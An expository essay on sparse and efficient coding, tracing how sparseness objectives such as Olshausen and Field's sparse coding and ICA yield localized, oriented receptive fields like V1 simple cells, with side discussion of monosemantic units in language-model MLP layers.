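# Sparse and efficient coding as a source of localized, feature-tuned units

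## What are feature-tuned units, and what is an efficient code?

Sparse coding represents information so that each input activates only a few units out of many. The idea comes from the study of the senses, where it belongs to a family of theories called efficient coding. According to these theories, the nervous system represents sensory input in a way that minimizes the number of nerve impulses, the number of active cells or the amount of wasted channel capacity. Sparse coding also interests researchers who study artificial neural networks, because if each unit of a network stood for one recognizable thing, a person could find out what the network represents by looking at its units one at a time.

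The two main questions are whether pressure for an efficient code leads to units that each stand for one thing, and whether ordinary training applies that pressure. Ordinary, or standard, training means gradient descent on a task loss, which repeatedly adjusts connection strengths to reduce errors at a task. It uses common activation functions, optimizers and weight decay, which pulls all connection strengths mildly towards zero. It includes no term that rewards sparse or interpretable units.

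### Units, features and axes

A unit, or neuron, is either a nerve cell in the brain or one coordinate of a layer in an artificial network. Its receptive field is the part and pattern of the input to which it responds. The standard example is the simple cell of the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to process visual input. Hubel and Wiesel (1962) studied the receptive fields of single cells there in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*. By their criteria, as restated in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*, a simple cell has distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions, sums its input roughly linearly, and has excitation and inhibition that balance under diffuse light. A cell with a long excitatory strip between two inhibitory ones therefore hardly reacts to even illumination but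 responds to a bright bar at the right place and angle. Its receptive field is localized, meaning it covers only a small contiguous region of the input. The bar is the cell's feature. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents or that is useful for its task.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Current language models are transformers, and their units of most interest are in the MLP layers, which apply a nonlinearity to each unit separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Softmax Linear Units* that features in early MLP layers often turn raw tokens into meanings, for example by handling words that span several tokens, while features in middle layers are more abstract. A unit in an early layer might activate only at the last token of one particular word.

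A feature-tuned, or monosemantic, unit responds to one feature, whereas a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. They grant that cats' paws and car fronts may share something that people have no word for, but they think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features together. Showing that a unit is feature-tuned also takes work. Elhage and colleagues describe how Cammarata and colleagues devoted two papers and seven lines of evidence to a handful of curve detectors in a vision network. In the brain, "one feature" may be too strict a standard. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells that use both a preferred and an anti-preferred feature to cover their full range of responses.

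A layer's activity is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and a feature could lie along any direction in that space. Whether the unit axes deserve special attention depends on what surrounds the layer. Suppose the activity vector $h = W_1x$ goes straight into another matrix multiplication, which gives the output $y = W_2h$. For any rotation $M$, we can replace $W_1$ with $MW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2M^{-1}$. This changes the activity of the individual units but not the output, because $W_2M^{-1}MW_1 = W_2W_1$. The network's behavior is therefore no reason to prefer the original axes to the rotated ones.

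A nonlinearity between the two matrices removes this freedom because it makes the computation depend on the choice of coordinate axes. ReLU, a common activation function, sets negative values to zero in each coordinate separately, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

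Researchers call such axes a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture or the optimizer treats them differently from rotated axes. Elhage and colleagues count a transformer's MLP activations as privileged, but not its token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input) or its residual stream (the running sum to which each layer adds its output). A privileged basis makes it plausible that features align with units but doesn't guarantee it. For instance, a network may use superposition, representing more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

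### What an efficient code economizes

The idea of an efficient code starts from the observation that images are redundant, which the psychologist Fred Attneave demonstrated with a guessing game in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (1954). He divided a picture of an ink bottle on the corner of a desk into 50 rows and 80 columns, with each cell black, white or brown, and had six people guess the cells one after another. Blind guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but they made between 13 and 26, mostly where a contour began or changed direction, because elsewhere the next cell continued a pattern they already knew. Attneave estimated that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits of information out of a possible 6,340, making it at least 97.5 percent redundant. He concluded that a major function of perception is to remove some of this redundancy.

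The same paper rules out the crudest version of one unit per thing, a separate cell for every possible state of the retina. If each of the retina's four million cones is either firing or not, there are about $10^{1,200,000}$ possible states, far more than the number of cells any brain could hold. So if each unit stands for a single thing, that thing has to be a part or property of a scene.

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, turned the idea into a hypothesis about nerve cells. He treated a nerve pathway as a channel and defined redundancy as the fraction of its capacity that the messages leave unused, $1 - H/(CT)$, where $H$ is the average information in a message, $T$ its average duration and $C$ the capacity. Sensory relays, he proposed, recode messages so that redundancy falls while little information is lost. The connection with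 nerve impulses comes from his simplifying assumptions. With $F$ fibers, $R$ time slots per second and an average of $I$ impulses per second in each fiber, the capacity is

$$C = -FR\left[\frac{I}{R}\log\frac{I}{R} + \left(1-\frac{I}{R}\right)\log\left(1-\frac{I}{R}\right)\right]$$

Capacity is greatest when fibers fire in half their slots, and below that point it falls as they fire less often. Barlow let only $I$ vary, so a relay that passes on the same information with less capacity must use fewer impulses. In this model, reducing redundancy is therefore equivalent to reducing the number of impulses.

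His smallest example has two fibers, A and B, entering a relay and two, X and Y, leaving it. The lossless code that uses the fewest impulses represents the most common input by silence and the rarest by both output fibers firing. If, for illustration, A and B are both silent 80 percent of the time, A fires alone 10 percent, both fire 9 percent and B fires alone 1 percent, the input averages 0.29 impulses per time slot. The relay can stay silent when A and B are silent, fire X alone for A alone, Y alone for A and B together, and both X and Y for B alone. The output then averages 0.21 impulses per time slot, with no information lost.

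In the new code, X fires whenever A and B differ. Making the code more economical has produced a unit tuned to a relation that neither input fiber carried, which Barlow described as "a specific, but not necessarily simple, feature". The words "not necessarily simple" matter because an experimenter who tried A alone and B alone would find X responding to two different stimuli, and might well call it polysemantic.

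Barlow also speculated, partly for amusement, that very few units, perhaps only one, might be active at the highest level at any instant. By 1972 he had settled on a small number of active "cardinal cells", each more selective than a unit in a typical distributed code but less selective than a "pontifical" cell.

These kinds of efficiency can be treated as one only while the number of units is fixed. Suppose there are sixteen equally likely inputs. Four on/off units can represent them using all sixteen possible patterns, with two units active on average and no redundancy. Sixteen units can instead represent them with only one unit active at a time. This code needs four times as many units, but each one stands for a single input, unlike the units in the first code.

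Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, distinguished compact codes from sparse distributed codes in vision. A compact code, such as principal components analysis produces, describes the input with fewer units while minimizing the average error. A sparse distributed code doesn't reduce the number of dimensions. Each of its units is as likely to respond as any other across the whole class of images, but unlikely to respond to any single image. The code converts redundancy in the images into redundancy in the pattern of firing. Field argued that the mammalian visual system is close to optimal for natural scenes only if the goal is a sparse code. As evidence, he showed that a model code's responses to 55 natural scenes were sparsest when the bandwidths of its filters matched those of cells in the visual cortex. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient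 coding*, then showed that a network that learns a sparse code for natural scenes develops receptive fields similar to those in V1.

Barlow himself reached much the same position. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he gave up the idea that an efficient code should use few neurons, partly because the anatomy contradicts it. About two million fibers run from the human eyes, while V1 alone probably has a billion neurons. He also argued that compressed codes are bad for learning. An animal needs to know how often things happen, and counting is hard when every unit is also active for many other inputs. In the simpler of two models he cites, counting $R$ different inputs reliably takes about $R$ units, although $\log_2 R$ would be enough to tell them apart (sixteen and four in the example above). He still held that few neurons should be active at once, but now as a way to make redundancy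 explicit, in the unequal frequencies with which units fire, rather than to remove it. This version of the theory bears most directly on feature-tuned units.

### Sparse in what sense?

The word "sparse" covers several properties. Activation sparsity means that few units are active on any one input. Weight sparsity means that most connections between units are exactly zero. Feature sparsity means that each feature is rarely present in the data, whatever code the network uses. For example, any given surname is rare in English text. If features are rare and each has its own unit, activation sparsity follows. It is doubtful, though, that one can infer from activation sparsity that features are rare and each has its own unit.

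Measuring activation sparsity takes a formula, and there are dozens. Neuroscientists often use one from Vinje and Gallant, which *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* applies to activities $r_1, \dots, r_n$:

$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum r_i/n\right)^2 / \left(\sum r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}$$

The activity vectors (4,0,0,0) and (2,2,2,2) have the same energy, since the squares sum to 16 in both. For the first, the squared mean is 1 and the mean square is 4, so $S = (1 - 1/4)/(3/4) = 1$. For the second, both are 4, so $S = 0$. The table adds an intermediate case and two other measures, the L1 norm and the Gini index. The L1 norm is the sum of absolute values, and it falls as a code becomes sparser. Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth.

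| Activity vector | Energy | L1 norm | Vinje–Gallant $S$ | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (2√2, 2√2, 0, 0) | 16 | 5.66 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

All three vectors have the same length, so a rotation can turn any one of them into any other. How sparse the activity is therefore depends on the choice of axes. In a purely linear layer that choice is arbitrary, so we can learn little about the network from the sparseness of its activity.

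The measures give the same order here, but they don't always. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met all six. One criterion is that multiplying every activity by the same constant should not change the measured sparsity. The L1 norm fails this criterion, so a network can lower an L1 penalty (a term in the training loss proportional to that norm) by shrinking all its activities and enlarging the next layer's weights, without changing how many units are active.

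Field measured sparseness by kurtosis. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian distribution, positive for a peaked one with heavy tails, and negative for a flat or two-valued one. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, doubt that it suits realistic responses, which are never negative. It behaves oddly on small examples. The pattern (4,0,0,0) is as sparse as four units can be, yet its excess kurtosis is −0.67.

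Any of these formulas can measure either population sparseness, which compares the activities of all units on one input, or lifetime sparseness, which compares one unit's activities across all inputs. The same code can look sparse by one measure and dense by the other. For example, if there are four units and four inputs, and all the units fire equally on the first input but on no others, each unit has a lifetime sparseness of 1, while the population sparseness on the first input is 0. If instead one unit fires equally on every input and the others never fire, population sparseness is 1 on every input, while the active unit's lifetime sparseness is 0.

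Sparseness in either direction does not measure whether a unit stands for one thing. A unit that responds to only one of a thousand inputs has a lifetime sparseness of 1, and a unit that responds equally to two unrelated inputs out of the thousand still scores 0.999.

A whole code can be sparse without its units being tuned to features. A network of 100 on/off units can represent 100 items with one unit per item, or about 75 million with any five units active at a time. Foldiak and Endres point out that these sparse patterns could be assigned to items at random. Each unit would then be active for nearly four million unrelated items, even though only 5 percent of units were ever active at once. For units to mean something, different parts of the pattern have to correspond to different aspects of the input, so that one part signals, say, the presence of a tiger whatever the color of the leaves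 around it. Foldiak and Endres suggest that a search for sparse codes might still find such parts because an image of millions of pixels has relatively few causes, and a code that describes the image with few active units may do so by picking out those causes.

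## How does a sparseness objective produce receptive fields like those of the visual cortex?

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, ran a search of this kind on photographs of natural scenery. The receptive fields of simple cells are localized, oriented and bandpass (each cell responds to detail within a limited range of sizes). Earlier unsupervised learning rules had reproduced some of these properties, but none had produced a set of functions that had all three and could also describe any image. Olshausen and Field asked whether requiring the description to be both accurate and sparse would be enough to produce such a set.

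Their model of an image is linear. A patch $I(x,y)$ is a weighted sum of basis functions $\phi_i$:

$$I(x,y) = \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Each basis function is a pattern the size of the patch and is the same for every image. The coefficients $a_i$ change from image to image, and each one is the activity of one unit. Learning a code means choosing the patterns. The equation hardly restricts that choice, because any 256 linearly independent patterns can reproduce every patch of 16×16 pixels exactly. The learned patterns therefore depend on what else we require of the coefficients.

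### Why decorrelation is not enough

Principal components analysis (PCA) finds orthogonal basis functions that capture as much variance as possible and have uncorrelated coefficients. When Olshausen and Field applied it to 8×8 patches of natural scenes, they got 64 functions that spread across the whole patch, and most of them didn't resemble any known cortical receptive field. The first few look oriented, but only because they consist of a handful of low frequencies.

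PCA uses nothing but the covariance between pairs of pixels. In natural images this depends, to a good approximation, on the displacement between the two pixels and not on where in the picture they lie. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, give this approximate translation invariance as the reason why principal components are extended and oscillating. In one dimension, with covariance $C(x-x')$,

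$$\sum_{x'} C(x-x')\,e^{ikx'} = \hat C(k)\,e^{ikx}$$

Multiplying a wave by the covariance matrix only rescales it, so the principal components are waves (apart from effects at the borders of the patch), which have no particular location.

PCA misses phase, the alignment of the waves. The sum $\sin x + \frac{1}{3}\sin 3x + \frac{1}{5}\sin 5x + \dots$ has a sharp step at $x = 0$ because all its waves rise through zero together there. If we shift each wave by a random amount, the step becomes irregular ripples, but the amplitudes stay the same, and they alone determine the pairwise correlations. Olshausen and Field report that noise with the amplitude spectrum of natural images and random phases has principal components that look identical to those of the photographs, so the edges in the photographs had no influence on what PCA found.

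Pairwise statistics also fail to capture orientation. In their workshop paper of the same year, Olshausen and Field took a picture of squiggly lines and measured the joint distribution of every pair of pixels within a radius of eight pixels. They synthesized a picture with similar pair statistics, and it contained no lines. When they matched the joint distribution of 3×3 blocks instead, the local oriented structure reappeared.

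One might think that PCA is merely the wrong way of using pairwise statistics. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, show why the problem goes deeper. Let $W$ be a matrix of filters that turns an image $x$ into outputs $u = Wx$. The outputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance whenever

$$W^TW = \langle xx^T\rangle^{-1}$$

If $W$ satisfies this condition, then so does $RW$ for any rotation $R$, since $(RW)^TRW = W^TW$. The same freedom to rotate left the axes of a purely linear layer arbitrary. One solution is PCA, whose filters are waves. Another is the symmetrical matrix, which Bell and Sejnowski call ZCA. Its filters have a center one pixel wide and an opposing surround, so they are localized but have no orientation. Pairwise statistics give no basis for choosing between these two solutions, or among their rotations.

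### A cost on activity

Olshausen and Field break the tie by adding a cost on activity. Their algorithm minimizes

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, and $\sigma$ is a scale factor. For $S(x)$ they tried $\log(1+x^2)$, $|x|$ and $-e^{-x^2}$, and got qualitatively similar results.

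The choice $|x|$ gives the L1 norm, and the other two likewise favor few active units over many when the total energy is the same. For example, with $\sigma = 1$, the total penalty under $\log(1+x^2)$ is 1.61 for the coefficients (2, 0) and 2.20 for (√2, √2). A squared penalty would be 4 for both pairs and for any rotation of them. Because the sparseness penalty applies to each coefficient separately and is not quadratic, it makes the axes of the code a privileged basis.

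The minimization runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop the basis functions stay fixed while the coefficients settle to an equilibrium for the current image:

$$\dot a_i = b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}a_j - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $b_i = \sum_{x,y}\phi_i I$ measures how well the image matches the pattern of unit $i$, and $C_{ij} = \sum_{x,y}\phi_i\phi_j$ measures how much two patterns overlap. The middle term subtracts what the active units already account for, so units with similar patterns inhibit each other. The last term pulls every coefficient towards zero. This pull is proportionally stronger on small coefficients, so weak responses fade and strong ones survive. For $S(x) = \log(1+x^2)$, the derivative $S'(x) = 2x/(1+x^2)$ is 160 percent of $x$ at $x = 0.5$ but only 8 percent at $x = 5$.

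The outer loop changes the basis functions, averaging over many images:

$$\Delta\phi_i(x,y) = \eta\,\big\langle a_i\,[I(x,y) - \hat I(x,y)]\big\rangle$$

where $\hat I$ is the reconstruction and $\eta$ the learning rate. The pattern of each active unit moves slightly towards whatever the reconstruction left out, in proportion to the unit's activity. Sparseness doesn't appear in this rule at all. It acts only through the coefficients, by suppressing the weak ones and so leaving an error for the patterns to correct. Over many images the algorithm arrives at patterns that lose little when the weak coefficients go.

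The activity cost, like an L1 penalty, can be lowered by shrinking the coefficients and enlarging the patterns to compensate. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting the length of each pattern so that every coefficient kept the same variance. Olshausen later called this normalization "rather ad hoc" in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (1996).

### The cost as an assumption about images

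That memo also develops a probabilistic reading of the cost, which Olshausen credits to Harpur and Prager. Suppose that nature makes an image by drawing each coefficient independently from the distribution $P(a_i) \propto e^{-\beta S(a_i)}$, adding up the patterns and then adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_N^2$. The negative log probability of an image together with its coefficients is then, apart from a constant,

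$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_N^2}\Big[\,|I - a\phi|^2 + 2\sigma_N^2\beta\sum_i S(a_i)\Big]$$

This is the cost $E$ up to scale, with $\lambda = 2\sigma_N^2\beta$. Settling finds the most probable coefficients for an image, and learning adjusts the patterns to maximize the probability of the photographs as a whole. The sparseness cost acts as a prior, an assumption about the coefficients made before seeing any image. The cost $\log(1+x^2)$ corresponds to a Cauchy distribution and $|x|$ to a two-sided exponential, or Laplacian. Both distributions have a sharp or narrow peak at zero and heavy tails.

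The correspondence is approximate. The probability of an image depends on every set of coefficients that could have produced it, but integrating over all of them is intractable, so the algorithm uses only the best set. Olshausen argues that this is reasonable when the noise is small and the distributions are smooth and have one peak.

In this reading, a sparseness penalty assumes that images have independent causes, each usually absent. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) point out in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* that with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the whole model becomes Gaussian and can describe only pairwise structure. The heavy tails of the sparse prior let the model make use of edges.

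### What the algorithm learned

Olshausen and Field tested the algorithm on artificial images with known components before applying it to photographs. The first set consisted of scattered pixels, each active independently with an exponentially distributed intensity. The second combined gratings, which are waves that fill the patch, in the same way. The third used overlapping Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out under a bell-shaped envelope. The algorithm started from random patterns and recovered the right components each time.

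I find the gratings the most informative of the three cases for understanding where localization comes from. The algorithm learned patterns from the gratings that weren't localized, because the sparse components of those images weren't localized either.

 The objective itself thus has no preference for small patterns, and localized units appear only when the images have localized structure.

For the main experiment, they used ten 512×512-pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They filtered them, cut out 16×16-pixel patches and trained 192 basis functions on the patches, again from random starting values. They used the logarithmic cost, with $\lambda/\sigma = 0.14$, and updated the basis functions after every 100 patches. The solution became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

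The vast majority of the learned patterns were well localized, with the exception of a few low-frequency ones. They were also oriented and varied in size, and together they covered position, orientation and scale. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and their average ratio of length to width was 1.3, compared with about 2 in the cortex. Both averages had a standard deviation of 0.5. The kurtosis of the coefficients rose from 7 with random patterns to 20 with the learned ones, and their entropy fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, with a reconstruction error of 10 percent of the image variance. Only the rise in kurtosis is due to learning. The initial value of 7 is well above zero because the settling process makes the coefficients sparse even with random patterns.

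The measurements shouldn't carry too much weight. Lewicki and Olshausen trained a closely related algorithm on the same photographs, with less noise and a Laplacian prior, and got an average bandwidth of 1.8 octaves. The cortical figure lies between the two results, which suggests that bandwidth depends a good deal on the modeler's settings. The aspect ratio was again 1.3, so both versions produced patterns that are too stubby. The qualitative result, that localization, orientation and a range of scales all appear together, is firmer. It doesn't establish that real cortical activity is sparse in the way the model requires, which is a separate biological question.

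A basis function is the pattern that a unit contributes to the reconstruction, whereas a receptive field describes what makes the unit respond. Olshausen and Field therefore mapped their units' receptive fields as a physiologist would, by presenting single spots at every position. The receptive fields had much the same form as the basis functions, but Olshausen and Field describe them in the workshop paper as somewhat more restricted in space, since sparsification makes each unit more selective.

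### Why edges favor short, oriented patterns

A small calculation helps explain the result. A code with one unit per pixel needs 16 active units to describe a vertical line that is one pixel wide and runs the full height of a 16×16 patch. A code of waves also needs 16, because a thin line contains every horizontal frequency. A code that has a unit whose pattern is the line itself needs only that one unit to be active.

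A pattern as long as the patch would seldom be useful, because real contours bend, break off and appear at any position and angle. Shorter patterns fit more contours, but each contour then takes more units to describe, so the useful length is a compromise. The workshop paper explains this in terms of phase. A perfectly straight edge has its phases aligned across all frequencies, whereas a curved, irregular edge has them aligned only locally. Field had earlier found that filters with a bandwidth of one to two octaves capture this local alignment best.

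The filtering of the photographs matters here because of the squared error. The amplitudes in natural images fall roughly in inverse proportion to frequency, so a wave with eight times the frequency of another has about one sixty-fourth of its power. An algorithm that minimizes squared error would spend most of its effort on coarse shading. Olshausen and Field multiplied each frequency $f$ by

$$R(f) = f\,e^{-(f/f_0)^4}, \qquad f_0 = 200 \text{ cycles per picture}$$

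The factor $f$ flattens, or whitens, the spectrum, and the exponential removes the highest frequencies, where the rectangular pixel grid causes artifacts. The filter does not change the phases, so the edges stay in place.

Whitening makes learning easier, but it doesn't create the oriented patterns. Bell and Sejnowski repeated their training on unwhitened images and got qualitatively similar filters, though much more slowly.

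### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski also obtained edge filters, using independent component analysis (ICA). ICA assumes that an image is a mixture $x = As$ of statistically independent sources $s$, and optimizes filters $W$ so that their outputs $u = Wx$ recover those sources. Independence is a much stronger condition than lack of correlation. The joint distribution of the outputs must equal the product of their separate distributions, so knowing one output gives no information about another.

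Their method passes each output through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and adjusts $W$ to maximize the joint entropy of the results $y_i$. Entropy is highest when each $y_i$ uses its whole range evenly and the $y_i$ share no information. With the logistic sigmoid the learning rule is

$$\Delta W \propto \big(\mathbf{1} + (1-2y)\,u^T\big)W$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix. Learning stops when the average of $(2y_i - 1)u_j$ is zero for every pair of different units. Since $2y_i - 1$ is a curved function of $u_i$, this condition involves higher-order statistics, and therefore phase.

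The training set was 17,595 patches of 12×12 pixels from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar subjects. Most of the 144 resulting filters were localized and oriented. Their outputs had an average excess kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for PCA and 4.5 for ZCA, although the method has no explicit sparseness objective.

An identity from information theory connects the two goals. For two outputs,

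$$H(u_1,u_2) = H(u_1) + H(u_2) - I(u_1;u_2)$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I$ is the information that the outputs share. Rotating whitened data leaves the joint entropy on the left unchanged, so making the outputs more independent also lowers their individual entropies. For a given variance the Gaussian has the highest entropy, and a sparse distribution has less. Hyvärinen (2014), in *Natural Image Statistics*, accordingly writes ICA of whitened images as a search for the orthogonal filters whose outputs have the smallest average absolute value, which is the L1 cost again. If images were Gaussian, the search would have nothing to find, because a whitened Gaussian cloud is round and looks the same along any set of axes.

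ICA and sparse coding are equivalent on natural images because of the statistics of those images. ICA can also recover sources that are not sparse, such as one that takes only the values +1 and −1, which is far from Gaussian but never zero. Bell and Sejnowski built the assumption of heavy-tailed sources into their sigmoid, and they acknowledge that ICA without this assumption would find a few components of natural images with lighter tails than a Gaussian.

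Olshausen's memo makes the relation between the algorithms exact. If there is no noise and there are as many units as input dimensions, only one set of coefficients fits each image, and the intractable integral disappears. Maximizing the probability of the images then means maximizing

$$-\Big\langle \sum_i S(W_i\cdot I)\Big\rangle + \log|\det W|$$

The first term rewards sparse outputs. The second stops the filters from shrinking to zero or becoming copies of one another, as the reconstruction error does in sparse coding. Following the gradient of this expression gives Bell and Sejnowski's learning rule if their sigmoid is the cumulative distribution function of the prior.

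The results differ in detail. Most of Bell and Sejnowski's filters responded to fine detail, whereas cells in the cortex cover several octaves. The matching basis functions looked like edges extending across the patch. When they used Olshausen's filtered photographs, they obtained localized basis functions at several scales, so some of the difference came from the preprocessing. Baddeley had argued that maximizing kurtosis would lead to filters only two pixels wide, and Bell and Sejnowski partly concede this objection, since very thin edge detectors dominated their set.

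Ricci and colleagues later obtained similar filters from larger patches, using 100,000 patches of 64×64 pixels from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They also studied how much data such learning requires, using synthetic inputs with one non-Gaussian direction hidden among $d$ whitened dimensions. They proved that FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs on the order of $d^4$ samples to find that direction in its first step, while the limit for efficient algorithms is about $d^2$. For a 16×16 patch ($d = 256$), ignoring constants, that is 4.3 billion samples compared with 66,000. On ImageNet patches, FastICA succeeded with a number of samples proportional to $d^2$, which they attribute to how strongly non-Gaussian real images are.

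To compare the efficiency of these codes, Lewicki and Olshausen estimated how many bits per pixel various sets of basis functions need to encode 8×8 patches at a fixed precision. They tested both whitened natural images and artificial images made of independent pixels.

| Basis functions | Natural images (bits per pixel) | Independent pixels (bits per pixel) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from natural images, Laplacian prior | 4.69 | 7.45 |
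| ICA | 4.80 | 7.28 |
| PCA | 5.43 | 5.06 |
| Fourier waves | 5.48 | 5.06 |
| Single pixels | 5.79 | 4.89 |

The learned functions are best for natural images and worst for independent pixels, which is consistent with the gratings example. On natural images they save about 14 percent compared with PCA, a modest gain given how different the units look. Estimates of this gain vary widely. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, note that some earlier studies judged the higher-order correlations in natural images generally insignificant, while others reported an extra gain of more than 100 percent for ICA.

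### More units than dimensions

Standard ICA needs as many units as input dimensions, but sparse coding also works with an overcomplete set, which has more basis functions than the input has effective dimensions. Lewicki and Olshausen compared a complete set for 12×12 patches with one twice as large, and found that the additional functions covered position, orientation and scale more densely.

On 8×8 patches, they found that doubling the number of functions made the code less efficient, raising its estimated length from 4.69 to 6.28 bits per pixel. Lewicki and Sejnowski had argued in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* that overcomplete sets can approximate the distribution of the data better. Lewicki and Olshausen suspect that the model's assumption of independent coefficients fails as functions are added, which is plausible, since two units with nearly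 the same pattern can hardly be independent. The outcome may also depend on the architecture. *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture*, by Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki, reports better efficiency from an overcomplete set of learned wavelets than from standard wavelets, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overcompleteness.

Overcompleteness changes how units respond. With a complete set of basis functions and exact reconstruction, each coefficient is a linear function of the image. With an overcomplete set, many combinations of coefficients give the same image, and the sparseness objective determines which one is used. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, explain that only the functions needed for a given input are then used, so responses are no longer purely linear.

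A two-pixel image shows the effect. Suppose unit 1 has the pattern (1, 0), unit 2 has (0, 1) and unit 3 has (1, 1)/√2. The units must reconstruct the image exactly, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of their activities. Units 1 and 2 could produce the image (1, 1) with an activity of 1 each, for a penalty of 2, but unit 3 can produce it alone with a penalty of 1.41, so only unit 3 responds. For the image (1, 0), unit 1 alone gives a penalty of 1. Using unit 3 would raise the penalty because another unit would have to cancel the unwanted pixel, so unit 3 stays silent even though its pattern overlaps with the image.

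Unit 3 responds only to both pixels together, which no linear unit could do. The competition makes units more selective than they would be from their weights alone. Without it, unit 3 would respond to either pixel about 71 percent as strongly as unit 1 or unit 2 does. Olshausen and Field propose that this sort of competition explains the weak nonlinearities of real simple cells, and they derive predictions about how cells should interact when an animal views naturalistic images.

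## Does the visual cortex use a sparse code?

Learned basis functions resemble the receptive fields of simple cells, but this resemblance alone can't establish that activity in the visual cortex is sparse, or that it is sparse because the cortex optimizes sparseness. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) reports that a broad family of learning rules produces localized receptive fields from natural images, and that sparse network activity isn't necessary for this. Determining how sparse the activity is requires recording from the cortex.

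### Receptive-field shapes

In 2002 Ringach published measurements of simple cells in macaque V1 that the sparse coding model of 1996 didn't fit well. Some real receptive fields are round blobs without orientation and others have many parallel stripes, but the model learned mainly edge detectors. Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the discrepancy to the penalty. They replaced the cost on the size of each activity with a cost on the number of active units:

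$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k (x_k - \hat x_k)^2 + \theta\, n_{\text{active}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the value of pixel $k$, $\hat x_k$ is its reconstruction and $\theta$ is the penalty for each active unit. The basis functions have length 1, so a unit with activity $a$ can lower the error term by at most $a^2/2$. Activating it can therefore lower the sum of error and penalty only if $|a|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\theta}$, which is about 0.79 at their setting of $\theta = 0.31$. This penalty sets weak responses to zero, whereas the smooth penalty of 1996 only shrinks them.

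Rehn and Sommer trained both versions with three times as many units as input dimensions and compared them with 146 monkey cells. The version that limits the number of active units learned blobs and striped fields as well as edge detectors, and the lengths and widths of its fields were distributed much like those of the monkey cells. Rehn and Sommer attribute the variety to the small number of active units, which averaged 4.8 out of 192 in one run on 8×8 patches. With so few active, they argue, each unit learns from a small sample of patches that match it closely.

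They chose $\theta$ for each model by its match to the monkey data, so the agreement is partly a fit. The model with the smooth penalty was tuned the same way, though, and still did not produce the blobs. A strict limit on active units may not be the only remedy. According to Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, an L1 penalty gives a similar variety of shapes if there are four times as many units as pixels, but that match is only qualitative.

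Their own concern was whether a brain could learn such a code. In the 1996 algorithm, the connection between a pixel and a unit changes in proportion to the reconstruction error, which depends on the activities and patterns of all the other units. A synapse has no access to that information. Zylberberg and colleagues used a rule that needs only the pixel value $x_k$, the unit's spike count $n_i$ and the present strength $Q_{ik}$ of the connection:

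$$\Delta Q_{ik} = \beta\, n_i\,(x_k - n_i Q_{ik})$$

where $\beta$ is a learning rate. If unit $i$ is the only active unit, the whole reconstruction of pixel $k$ is $n_iQ_{ik}$, and the local rule is identical to the older one. If a few uncorrelated units are active, the two rules agree approximately when averaged over many images. Sparseness thus has a use besides economy, since it allows synapses to learn a joint description of the image from local information.

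Two further local rules keep the activity sparse and uncorrelated. Inhibition between two units grows when they fire together more often than expected by chance, and each unit's threshold adjusts to keep its firing rate near a low target. With 1,536 spiking units and 16×16 patches, the network learned receptive fields that spanned the range of shapes in the macaque data, based on a comparison of 299 model units with 116 macaque cells. The other 134 macaque cells gave no usable fit to a Gabor function, so the agreement applies only to the more regular cells.

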